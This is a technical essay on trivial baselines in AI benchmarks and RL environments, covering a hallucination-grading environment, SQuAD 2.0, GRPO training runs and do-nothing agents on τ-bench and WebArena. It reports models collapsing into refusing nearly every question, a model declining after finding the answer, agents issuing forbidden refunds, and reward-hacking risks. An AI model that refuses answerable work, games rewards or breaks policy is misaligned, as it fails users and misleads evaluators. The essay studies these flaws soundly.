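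| 46 | 0.129 | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| Reported mean | 0.175 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.110 |

The best run scored two and a half times as high as the worst. The rule makes no random choices, so this difference comes from which questions were drawn.

The developer reports a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.15 for the overall mean. That is the mean plus and minus one standard deviation, which describes how much single runs differ and not how uncertain their average is. For the average of five runs with standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval is

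mean ± 2.776 · s/√5, or mean ± 1.24s

where 2.776 comes from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The next table applies this to the published scores.

| | Published "95%" interval | Recomputed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.14–0.21 | 0.13–0.22 |
| Task 2 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Task 3 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Overall | 0.07–0.15 | 0.06–0.16 |

The mistake makes little difference here, but only because there were five runs. With five runs, one standard deviation either side of the mean is about a 91% interval. With 20, the same mistake would make the interval more than twice as wide as it should be.

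Both sets of intervals assume the five runs are independent, but the runs may not be. The *AutoClean-AI Inference Script*, which another developer appears to have adapted from this project for a data-cleaning environment, seeds each episode with the run's seed plus the episode's number. Run 42 would then use episode seeds 42, 43 and 44, and run 43 would use 43, 44 and 45. If the original script does the same, the five runs contain only seven distinct episodes per task instead of 15. If the episodes are also equally variable, the true standard error would be about twice the calculated one, and the overall interval would widen to roughly 0.02 to 0.20. Seeds spaced further apart, such as 100, 200 and 300, would avoid the overlap.

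### Five models on one seed

The developer tested five language models, each with a single run on seed 42. None had been trained with RL in the environment. The last column gives each model's score minus the baseline's score on that seed, 0.088.

| Model | Provider | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Overall | Lead over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Groq | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
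| Llama 3.3 70B | Groq | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Groq | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | OpenRouter | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Hugging Face | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The best model is reported to score 4.6 times the baseline, a ratio that divides the model's score on seed 42 by the baseline's average over five seeds. This understates the model's advantage on seed 42, where the ratio is 0.51/0.088, or 5.8. The ratio would be 3.6 using the baseline's best run and 9.1 using its worst, while the lead in points would only range from 0.37 to 0.45. Assuming a maximum score of 1, since the developer didn't report an oracle score, Qwen3-32B's normalised score on seed 42 is 0.46.

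The models' scores have no error bars. If the reward for a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 1, an average over 45 answers has a standard error of about 0.05. Another seed could easily change the order of the top three models. Chance is less likely to explain even the weakest model's lead over the baseline.

Using the same seed may not give every policy the same questions. The environment raises the difficulty as a policy succeeds, so a strong model could get harder questions than the baseline. It also loads about 50,000 examples at startup and the rest in the background. If the later examples join the pool as they load, the questions drawn also depend on how long the server has been running.

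The developer gives 0.20 as the hackathon's required score, and all five models exceeded it. Under another participant's *OPENENV_SUBMISSION_CHECKLIST.md*, an untuned language model should score at least 0.6 on the easy task. None of the five did, though Qwen3-32B came close with 0.56.

### Why an 8B model beat a 72B one

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42, while Qwen2.5-72B, with nine times as many parameters, scored 0.24. Under the same assumption about the spread of rewards, that difference is about two and a half standard errors. The pattern of scores suggests causes other than chance, though the difference could still be chance.

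All three models that ran on Groq scored at least 0.42, and the two that ran elsewhere scored 0.26 or less, so the gap may come from how the test script reached the models. The *AutoClean-AI Inference Script* eventually submits the heuristic's action in place of the model's when a call fails or it can't parse the reply. It logs a warning for some of these failures, but the results file doesn't include a count of them.

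If the original script has the same fallback, Qwen2.5-72B's score could combine the model's own answers with the fallback's. Suppose its working calls scored 0.45, like Llama 3.3 70B's, and its failed calls scored the baseline's 0.088. Then 26 failures in 45 calls would produce the reported 0.24. Calculated separately for each task, the failures would number about 10, 13 and 4 out of 15, which is more uneven than random failures would usually be.

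The model may also have refused often, which would explain why it did best on task 3, where many questions have no answer. Or it may have phrased its answers in a way that the grader matched poorly with the references. The developer could distinguish these explanations by logging whether each answer came from the model or the fallback.

A fallback would also weaken the comparison with the baseline. A model that never returned a usable reply would tie with the baseline instead of scoring 0, and a few good replies would put it ahead.

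The run times are another reason to doubt that conditions were equal. On the same seed, Llama 3.1 8B finished in 40 seconds and the baseline took 56, even though the baseline doesn't call a model. The other four baseline runs took 44 to 52 seconds, so a slow start on the first run doesn't explain the difference. Shorter answers may take less time to grade, or the developer may have changed the grader between runs.

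### Whether the lead measures resistance to hallucination

The baseline hardly hallucinates, so the models' lead over it doesn't support the developer's conclusion that the environment measures resistance to hallucination. The baseline takes its answer and its quotation from the passage, so it can't invent a name, a date or a source. It can still distort a number by cutting it at the decimal point, or give a wrong answer with too much confidence. Since the models can fabricate almost no less than the baseline does, their lead must come from something else, most likely from answering the question.

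A reward that only penalised unsupported claims would rank the policies very differently. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes such a reward for training models on open-ended tasks. An output scores 0 if anything in it contradicts documents retrieved from the web, and 1 otherwise. The paper argues for a binary reward because continuous factuality scores can be vulnerable to reward hacking. Under this rule, the first-sentence policy would earn 1 on nearly every question whose passage agrees with the retrieved documents. An environment for question answering therefore has to reward correct answers as well, but then a model can raise its total without inventing less.

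The grader in *HallucinationGuard-Env* also does not clearly distinguish wrong answers from invented ones. One of its explanations for a hallucination is "ground truth mismatch", meaning the answer differs from the reference. A sentence copied from the passage could therefore count as a hallucination just because it answers a different question.

A direct test would give the grader pairs of equally wrong answers, one copied from the passage and one invented, with the same confidence and the same genuine quotation. If the copied answers consistently scored higher, that would show that the grader penalizes invention. The environment already returns a hallucination flag at every step, but the published leaderboard does not include hallucination rates.

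The models' lead is better evidence that they used the question, although some correct answers may have come from memory. ARC, NQ-Open and TruthfulQA contain no passages in their standard releases, and the documentation doesn't explain where the environment gets passages for them. If the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, a model can earn the correctness component by using outside knowledge, which the environment is supposed to discourage.

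The first-sentence rule is also probably not the strongest simple baseline. The *Batch Evaluation Script for HallucinationGuard-Env* contains a second heuristic, which has no published scores. It returns the sentence that shares the most words with the question, and declines to answer if that sentence shares fewer than two. This should do better on datasets like SQuAD, where questions often reuse the passage's wording.

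The second rule is still crude. When the question is what year the footbridge reopened, it picks the first sentence because the question and the sentence share the words "the" and "in". It treats "reopen?" and "reopened" as different words. Its confidence is 0.5 plus 0.05 for each shared word, or 0.6 here, so its answer and confidence are the same as the first rule's. But when the question is who designed the bridge, it finds only one shared word and correctly declines to answer. The script reports the share of answers with a grounding score above 0.7 as "accuracy", so a policy could score well by copying irrelevant sentences.

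These results don't show how training in the environment would affect a model. The package page for *openenv-halluguard*, an earlier release of the project's software, includes a five-line training example but no results from it. The example's reward function receives the model's prompts but ignores them, passing only the answers to the environment. It does not ensure that the environment grades each answer against the question the model saw. If the questions differed, the model would learn from rewards for unrelated questions, and a policy that ignored the question would be at no disadvantage.

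### The baseline as a check on the documented reward

A fixed rule can also test whether a published formula describes the reward the grader gives. Unlike a language model's scores on the nine components, some of the first-sentence rule's scores can be predicted from how it works. Its quotation is always word for word from the passage, so it should get full marks for citation. Its answer is also copied from the passage, so it should get full or nearly full marks for grounding and AlignScore.

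The next table shows what the formula would pay for these components if every other component paid nothing.

| Task | Citation alone | Citation, grounding and AlignScore | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.40 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 0.44 | 0.090 |

The reported scores are far below the third column on every task. On tasks 2 and 3, they are also below the reward for citation alone, which does not depend on any model's judgement. The lowest single result, 0.002 on task 2 with seed 46, is about 1/75 of that reward.

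Changes in the weights don't explain the gap. The weights listed for *openenv-halluguard* sum to 1.00, but grounding, citation and AlignScore still total 0.40. According to the web page for *HallucinationGuard-Env*, AlignScore and BERTScore have more weight on task 2, but the published table doesn't show this. More weight on AlignScore should raise the copying rule's reward and widen the gap.

A deduction at the end of each episode would explain part of it. *DataQualityGuard-Env* is another developer's copy of the code that defines the tasks, with "hallucination" replaced throughout by "data quality" (which produced the plural "data_qualitys"). In this copy, the task score is the average reward per step minus a penalty, plus 0.02 for completing five steps. The penalty is the average hallucination score (at most 1) multiplied by 0.20, 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the task.

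Even the largest possible penalty does not account for all the reported scores. On task 1 it would reduce 0.36 to 0.18, close to the reported 0.175, but only if the grader treated every copied sentence as a complete fabrication. On task 2 it would leave 0.17, but the reported score is 0.064. On task 3 it would leave at least 0.13 after a further small deduction for overconfidence, but the reported score is 0.090. The 0.02 bonus also makes a score of 0.002 impossible unless all three episodes ended early. The original project must have used a different calculation, or the rewards for single steps were already lower than the formula implies.

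There are signs of the second possibility. The notes for task 1 in *DataQualityGuard-Env* mention a "hard penalty" of up to 0.4, applied after the weighted sum, which the formula leaves out. A penalty that large could cancel the copying rule's entire reward. The documentation for *HallucinationGuard-Env* also gives two different ranges for the step reward, −1 to 1 and 0 to 1. In its sample output, a correct, supported answer with a genuine quotation and a confidence of 0.9 receives 0.85, although the formula would give 1. That output may be only an illustration.

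Missing passages are another possible cause. If the environment supplies empty text for a dataset such as NQ-Open, the rule returns an empty answer and an empty quotation and may receive no credit for either.

The documentation doesn't explain the gap. The cause should be visible in the grader's code, which the documentation lists as server/grader.py in the project's public repository. One could also run a baseline answer through the interactive page, which displays the score for each component, and compare the result with the formula.

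If the grader followed the published formula, the first-sentence rule would average at least 0.40 across the three tasks. A score of 0.40 would place it well above GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen2.5-72B on the leaderboard, and only 0.02 below Llama 3.1 8B.

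## Refusing every question

The refusal policy declines every question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang reported its score in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), when they released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original dataset. On an unanswerable question, declining scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. Declining an answerable question scores 0.

The refusal policy averaged 48.9% F1 on the test set, which is the share of test questions without an answer (4,332 of 8,862). The last column below uses this score as the floor and the human score, instead of an oracle's, as the ceiling.

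| Policy | Test F1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 48.9 | 0 |
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 62.1 | 0.33 |
| DocumentQA | 62.3 | 0.33 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 66.3 | 0.43 |
| People | 89.5 | 1 |

On the original SQuAD, where the refusal policy scores 0, the best of these designs scored 85.8% and people scored 91.2%. Measured from the refusal policy's score on each dataset, that design closed 94% of the gap to human performance on the old questions and 43% on the new ones.

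The score for refusing every question depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Only a third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions are unanswerable, so the same policy would earn an average training reward of 0.33.

The refusal score also doesn't show how hard the unanswerable questions are to recognise. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked crowdworkers for questions that fit the paragraph and had a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act. For comparison, the researchers also generated unanswerable questions automatically, either by pairing questions with other paragraphs or by swapping words such as names and numbers. About half the questions were unanswerable in all three development sets, so always refusing would score about 50%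 on each. The best model scored 67.6% on the set with crowdworkers' questions, but 83.0% and 89.6% on the two with automatic ones.

### Why refusal has to pay

If a grader gave no reward for refusals, the refusal policy would score 0, but a model would also have no reason to decline. When a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model that doesn't know who designed the Harlow footbridge can only gain by inventing a name. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that RL with this kind of reward selects against declining across the whole training distribution.

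The same incentive affects leaderboards. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But counting only the questions each model attempted, o3 was right 58.2% of the time and GPT-5 64.3%. GPT-5 had the lower overall accuracy because it declined 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined only 1.9%.

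Grounded question answering therefore has to reward refusal. A policy can earn that reward without reading anything, so it is worth running a constant policy that always returns the refusal sentence.

### The expected reward and the threshold for answering

Let u be the share of unanswerable questions, a the payment for refusing an answerable question, and c the payment for refusing an unanswerable one. The refusal policy earns a on a share 1 − u of the questions and c on the rest, so its expected reward is

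a(1 − u) + cu

The score for refusing every question rises linearly from a, when every question has an answer, to c, when none does. SQuAD 2.0 has a = 0 and c = 1, so the score equals u, the fraction of questions without an answer.

A similar calculation shows when a model should answer. For a single question, let q be the probability that it is unanswerable and p the probability that the model's answer would be correct. If a correct answer pays 1 and a wrong one 0, answering earns p on average and refusing earns a(1 − q) + cq. Answering pays better when

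p > a(1 − q) + cq

If a model cannot distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, q equals u for every question, and the threshold equals the refusal policy's expected reward. If the fraction of the model's answers that are correct is below this threshold, the model gets a higher expected reward by refusing every question.

When a correct answer pays r and a wrong one pays w, the threshold becomes

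p > (a(1 − q) + cq − w) / (r − w)

One popular scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for any refusal. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rational policy then answers only when p, its probability of being correct, exceeds λ/(1 + λ), a result that dates from 1970. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 4 puts it at 80%. The refusal policy scores 0 under this rule, whatever the share of unanswerable questions. A model that always answers scores below 0 if its accuracy is under the threshold.

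### HallucinationGuard-Env's payments for refusal

*HallucinationGuard-Env* checks for refusal phrases such as "I don't know" and "not in the context". Its documentation lists a reward of 0.65 to 0.80 for refusing an unanswerable question and 0.30 for refusing an answerable one. The 0.30 is meant to penalize not trying, but it is nearly three times the first-sentence rule's average reward.

Under these rewards, a policy that refuses every question would score at least 0.30, and more if some questions had no answer. The table shows what share of questions would have to be unanswerable for this policy to match each published score.

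| Policy | Reported score | Share needed if c = 0.80 | Share needed if c = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence rule | 0.11 | None | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.24 | None | None |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | None | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 30% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.51 | 42% | 60% |

These figures are calculated from the documentation rather than measured in a run. The developer has published neither a score for the refusal policy nor the share of unanswerable questions. That share is probably well below 42% across all 38 datasets, because many of them, such as the science exams, have an answer for every question. The first-sentence rule also received much less reward than the published formula implies, and whatever caused that could lower the reward for refusing too.

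A third reward could raise the refusal policy's score. The documentation lists 0.50 for "refusal with low confidence", without specifying whether the question must be unanswerable. If any refusal qualifies, a policy that always refuses and states a low confidence would score 0.50 even if every question had an answer, only 0.01 below the best model. Running the refusal policy at several stated confidences would show whether it does.

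Two of the five models averaged less than the 0.30 earned by refusing every question, so training could have raised their reward by teaching them to refuse everything.

### Training answers first and refusals second

Setting a to 0, as SQuAD 2.0 does, is one way to weaken the refusal policy. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a training order. Its method, Ground-GRPO, uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that samples a group of replies to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours that reply.

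In the first stage, the model trains on 300 answerable questions, and refusing earns only the points for correct formatting. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a reward for refusing. The table gives the second-stage rewards for a reply with one statement. Correct formatting adds 2 points in every case.

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
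|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the standard wording | 0 | About 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct answer, wrong citation | 0.5 | Not possible |
| Correct answer, correct citation | 1.5 | Not possible |

Excluding formatting points, a policy that refuses every question averages 0.5, one that always answers wrongly averages 0.25, and an oracle averages 1.25. Constant refusal therefore gets 40% of the reward available for content, which still makes it a serious baseline.

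The rewards also favour guessing, because an attempt at an answerable question earns 0.5 even if it is wrong. Assuming correct citations, answering beats refusing when p > 1.5q − 0.5, where p is the probability that the answer is correct and q is the probability that the question is unanswerable. If q is below one third, even an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward than a refusal.

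Sim and colleagues tested the method on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Their main measure, Trust-Score, is the average of F1 scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and citations. Training in two stages beat the second stage alone in seven of the nine model-dataset pairs, with an average gain of 6.8%. The refusal score improved most, by 15.8% on average.

Models trained only on the second stage refused too rarely, so the staging did not work by preventing universal refusal. On ExpertQA, a dataset the models had not trained on, the reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 98% of the questions after the second stage alone and 45% after both stages. Only about 31% of the questions were answerable, judging by the refusal score of a model that answered all of them.

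Without the reasoning step, two of the trained models became almost constant policies. On QAMPARI, where 70.5% of questions are unanswerable, Qwen3-4B answered 99.8% of all questions and Llama 3.1 8B answered every one. Before training, the same Llama model had answered no more than about 4%. The trained models' refusal scores were 23.1 and 22.8. Always refusing would score 41.4 on that measure, which averages an F1 for refusing unanswerable questions (here 82.7) and an F1 for answering the rest (here 0). If constant refusal scores zero for answers and citations, its Trust-Score is 13.8, about one point below the trained models' 14.9 and 14.6. Sim and colleagues do not report a constant policy, so readers could easily miss how close these scores are.

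Other runs made the opposite error, refusing to answer after the model had found an answer in its reasoning. One model was asked who had scored the most goals in world football. In its reasoning, it found support for Josef Bican, with 805 goals, and settled on him, but it then replied that it couldn't find an answer in the search results. Sim and colleagues added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the final decision, which raised agreement by 8% on average but lowered Trust-Score by 1.2%.

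### Disqualifying replies that avoid the request

Some benchmarks contain no questions that a model should decline. Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and a request that the document can satisfy. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as accurate if the document supports every claim that needs support. A reply without any such claims would pass, so always replying "I can't help with that" could score close to 100%, while the best model averaged 85.8%.

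The benchmark therefore has a second test, in which LLM judges decide whether each reply sufficiently addresses the request. A reply that fails counts as inaccurate. For example, one failing reply to a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the reply gives no reasons. In the formula, u is 0 and the test reduces a from about 1 to 0.

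In the first version, a reply failed only if all three judges rejected it. Jacovi and colleagues report that this rule lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The models' average scores fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from first place to second.

The filter was lenient. On 450 human-labelled replies, the three judges apparently missed 63%, 74% and 81% of those that should have failed. If these rates were instead for replies that should have passed, scores would have dropped far more. A reply failed only if all three judges agreed, so together they missed at least 81%. The filter would probably catch a policy of refusing every question, because a flat refusal is easier to recognise than a vague summary, but the published results don't include such a policy.

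Cheng and colleagues' second version, from December 2025, keeps the same prompts and still counts disqualified replies as inaccurate, but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score in their table, at 74.2%. Neither version tests whether a model declines when it should, because every request has an answer in its document.

### Training runs that collapsed into refusal

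A training environment that includes unanswerable questions can't disqualify every refusal. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats a fixed reward for abstaining as an adjustable setting that controls how often a model abstains. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the reward's effect depends on what the model can do when training starts.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount for a refusal. Some runs started from the original model and others from a version already trained on 5,000 examples of a stronger model's searches.

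| Starting model | Payment for refusal | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| Original | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% |
| Original | 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% |
| Trained on examples | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| Trained on examples | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Trained on examples | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% |

A reward of 0.05 for refusing was enough to make the original model refuse almost every question, even though it could have learned to get about 0.49 by answering. Zhang and colleagues say this happened because refusing is easier than a multi-step search.

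GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed. Suppose a group of G replies has one refusal, which pays r, and all the other replies are wrong. The refusal's advantage is

(r − r/G) / (r√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

The reward r cancels out, so in such a group a reward of 0.05 encourages refusal as strongly as a reward of 1 would. A group with several correct answers has an average reward above 0.05, so a refusal's advantage is negative. This would explain why the model that had already learned to search did not collapse.

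Changing the mix of questions had equally unpredictable effects. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the original model refused 52.2% of the evaluation questions and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%, while the model trained on examples refused only 1.8%.

Zhang and colleagues address this by setting a different reward for refusing each question. They measure the model's success rate p on the question beforehand and start the refusal reward at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, the average reward for answering exceeds this starting value once p is above about 0.25. They then lower the refusal reward whenever the model refuses more often than expected, down to −1 if it refuses everything, which makes constant refusal the worst policy. For the model trained on examples, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy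 over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

Che and colleagues found a similar collapse under the rule that penalises wrong answers. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model answer less often. The update to the model's tendency to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering, so it shrinks towards zero as P does. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its effect on this tendency shrinks by the same factor. The model can therefore remain stuck refusing almost every question.

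In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed into refusing every question within ten training steps, even questions it could still answer correctly. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero during the collapse, so the training curve looks like progress. Plotting the refusal policy's score, which is exactly 0, on the same graph would show that the model was converging to that policy.

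They also show that GRPO can erase the intended penalty. When a group contains at most one answer among many refusals, dividing by the standard deviation gives a wrong answer the same negative advantage whatever λ is. The threshold for answering then moves to 50%, even when the intended threshold is 82% (λ = 4.5), so the model learns to answer questions it was meant to decline.

Che and colleagues fix this by removing refusal from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence k between 0 and 1. The reward for the confidence is 1 − (Y − k)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

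This removes the refusal policy but creates a different constant policy. A model that always returns nonsense with a confidence of 0 earns the full 1 point for confidence, because its answers are always wrong. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness. If the two rewards have equal weight, an answer with probability p of being correct and an honest confidence of p averages 1 + p². Nonsense still averages 1, so it scores lower than any such answer that has a chance of being right.

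## τ-bench: an agent that does nothing

Customer-service agents have to decline some requests, so an environment that tests them can end up rewarding an agent that does nothing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes one such environment, built at the software company Sierra, with two domains, an airline and an online shop.

In each task, GPT-4 plays a customer who follows a hidden instruction. The agent talks to this customer, reads a policy document, and calls tools that look up or change records in a database. The airline has 50 tasks and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The shop has 115 tasks and 1,000 orders. The tools enforce a few rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy document, so an agent that ignores them can carry out a forbidden request.

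### How the grader works

The reward for a task is 1 or 0:

reward = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to a target the annotators prepared, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every item on a list of required text. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions "54.04" and "41.64", regardless of how it words its messages or what it looks up.

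Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database state, which lets a simple comparison replace a human judge. They acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be enough to show success. For example, an agent could process the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy.

To find faulty tasks, τ-bench ran each retail task more than 40 times with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks the agent rarely or never passed. This method finds ambiguous or impossible tasks, but it can't find tasks that are too easy.

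### One forbidden refund

Zhu and colleagues describe an airline task in which a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable, and decline, so the target database is the same as the starting database. The list of required text is empty, so r_output is 1 whatever the agent writes. The table applies the formula to four possible agents.

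| What the agent does | Final database | r_action | r_output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, explains the rule and declines | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancels the flight and refunds it | Changed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns at once without reading the request | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Promises a refund but never issues it | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task detects one serious error, the forbidden refund, but an agent that ignores or misleads the customer still gets full marks.

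### What the trivial agents score

Zhu and colleagues ran two trivial agents. One does nothing and returns immediately. The other outputs all the data without changing any of it. The second agent also passes some tasks that require a short piece of text, such as "4", because the grader only checks whether the text occurs somewhere in the agent's messages. The last column shows the results Yao and colleagues had reported for an agent built on GPT-4o.

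| Domain | Tasks | Do nothing | Output all the data | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 38% | 40% | about 35% |
| Retail | 115 | 6.0% | 9.6% | about 61% |

The trivial agents' airline scores correspond to 19 and 20 tasks passed. The higher score, 40%, is the floor, and GPT-4o scored below it. Assuming an oracle would score 100%, GPT-4o's normalised score is −0.08 on airline tasks and 0.57 on retail tasks.

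The gap between 35% and 38% is one or two tasks, which is too small to show that GPT-4o was worse than inaction. But since doing nothing scored 38%, a score of 35% was not by itself evidence of skill. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's criterion as capturing both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the correct sequence of actions, but the criterion measures neither on the 19 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

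Inaction looks even better on pass^k, the measure that Yao and colleagues designed for reliability. It is the chance that an agent passes a task in all of k independent trials, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that passed every task 80% of the time would have a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%. The do-nothing agent passes a given task either always or never, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports an average pass^5 of 20.8% for 13 agents on the airline tasks. If the tasks had not changed since Zhu and colleagues' test, that is just over half of what inaction earns.

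### Five retail tasks or seven

A later audit, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), found a lower do-nothing score for retail, with an empty run passing 5 of the 115 tasks (4.3%). Zhu and colleagues report 6.0%, which is closest to 7 tasks (6.1%).

Neither paper explains the difference. The task files may have changed between the two tests, and Zhu and colleagues limit their findings to the version they assessed. The two groups may also have counted differently. The audit attributes all five passes to tasks that require no database change and no text. A do-nothing agent could pass a task whose answer key lists a change that has no effect, and a count of empty answer keys would miss that task.

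The audit, which mainly covers a benchmark called ComtradeBench, also tested τ-bench's grader by editing a successful run. The run scored 1 unedited, 0 with one corrupted database change, and 0 with a wrong answer. The grader therefore detects wrong actions, so a test that used only wrong actions would have found no fault in it. The audit's summary card for τ-bench marks the "null floor" check as passed, even though the audit had found five tasks that give credit for an empty run.

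The audit also shows that the models' scores vary in ways that the trivial agent's score doesn't. GPT-4o passed between 40% and 67% of the same 15 retail tasks, depending on which of τ-bench's four programs connected it to the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% on one test and 87% when the test was repeated with nothing changed.

### Empty replies in WebArena

WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests on websites, also rewards an agent that does nothing, but because of a different flaw. For some tasks the answer key is "N/A", and a language model judges whether the agent's reply matches. Zhu and colleagues found that this judge accepts an empty reply. On their scorecard, the do-nothing agent scores 4.4, evidently a percentage.

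In τ-bench, the database comparison works as designed, but some tasks have no other requirement. In WebArena, the judge wrongly accepts an empty reply when a request has no answer, even though the reply doesn't tell the user that. It also accepted a reply of 45 minutes plus 8 minutes to a question about travel time, although the correct total was 63 minutes.

WebArena's developers could defeat the do-nothing agent by rejecting empty replies, but a refusal policy that always replies "N/A" would still pass every task whose correct answer is "N/A".

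### Why subtracting 38 points is wrong

Forbidden requests are a fair test of judgement, because an airline can't use an agent that refunds every ticket on request. Models do break the rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gave an agent on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a program that blocks forbidden changes. In one experiment, the program blocked 33 calls, including 14 cancellations that the rules didn't allow and six changes to basic-economy tickets. The agent's pass rate rose by 15 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26).

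τ-bench's scoring of these tasks is flawed because the score depends only on whether the agent refrains from acting. A model that reads the policy and declines gets the same reward as the do-nothing agent, even though only the model has shown judgement.

Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as "overestimating performance by 38%". That is true of the do-nothing agent, but not necessarily of a model. Let u be the share of tasks that inaction passes, x the share of those tasks that a model passes, and y the share of the remaining tasks that it passes. The model's score is

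s = ux + (1 − u)y

The do-nothing agent has x = 1 and y = 0. With its score as the baseline and an oracle score of 1, the model's normalised score is

(s − u) / (1 − u) = y − u(1 − x) / (1 − u)

This equals y, the share of the other tasks that the model solves, only if the model passes every task that an agent doing nothing passes. If the model failed all of those tasks, the result would be 0.61 lower with u = 0.38.

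A model that scores 50% on the airline tasks passes 25 of 50. Those 25 could include all 19 tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing, plus 6 of the other 31, or they could all be among the other 31. Subtracting the do-nothing score of 38% leaves 12 points, or 6 tasks, which is only the minimum number of other tasks the model could have solved. If a model scores below 38%, subtraction gives a negative number, even though anywhere from none to all of the tasks it passed could be among the other 31.

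This uncertainty affects published results. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard for the 50 original tasks, lists 13 agents with accuracies from 21.3% to 58.8%. Four score below 38%. The best agent passed about 29 tasks on average, and at least 10 of those, possibly all 29, are tasks that an agent would fail by doing nothing.

The weak agents may have granted forbidden requests, mishandled permitted ones, or both. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which examined agent logs from several benchmarks, describes a case of mishandling in which a customer asked to keep the return flights in economy class and Claude Opus 4.1 put every flight in business class. Reporting x and y separately would show which kind of error is more common, and evaluators can calculate both from existing per-task results.

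### Making inaction fail

One of Yao and colleagues' examples avoids the problem. A customer wants to change a basic-economy flight. The policy forbids this but allows the agent to offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. If the customer accepts, the target database differs from the starting one, so an agent that does nothing fails. The agent must still recognise that the original request is forbidden.

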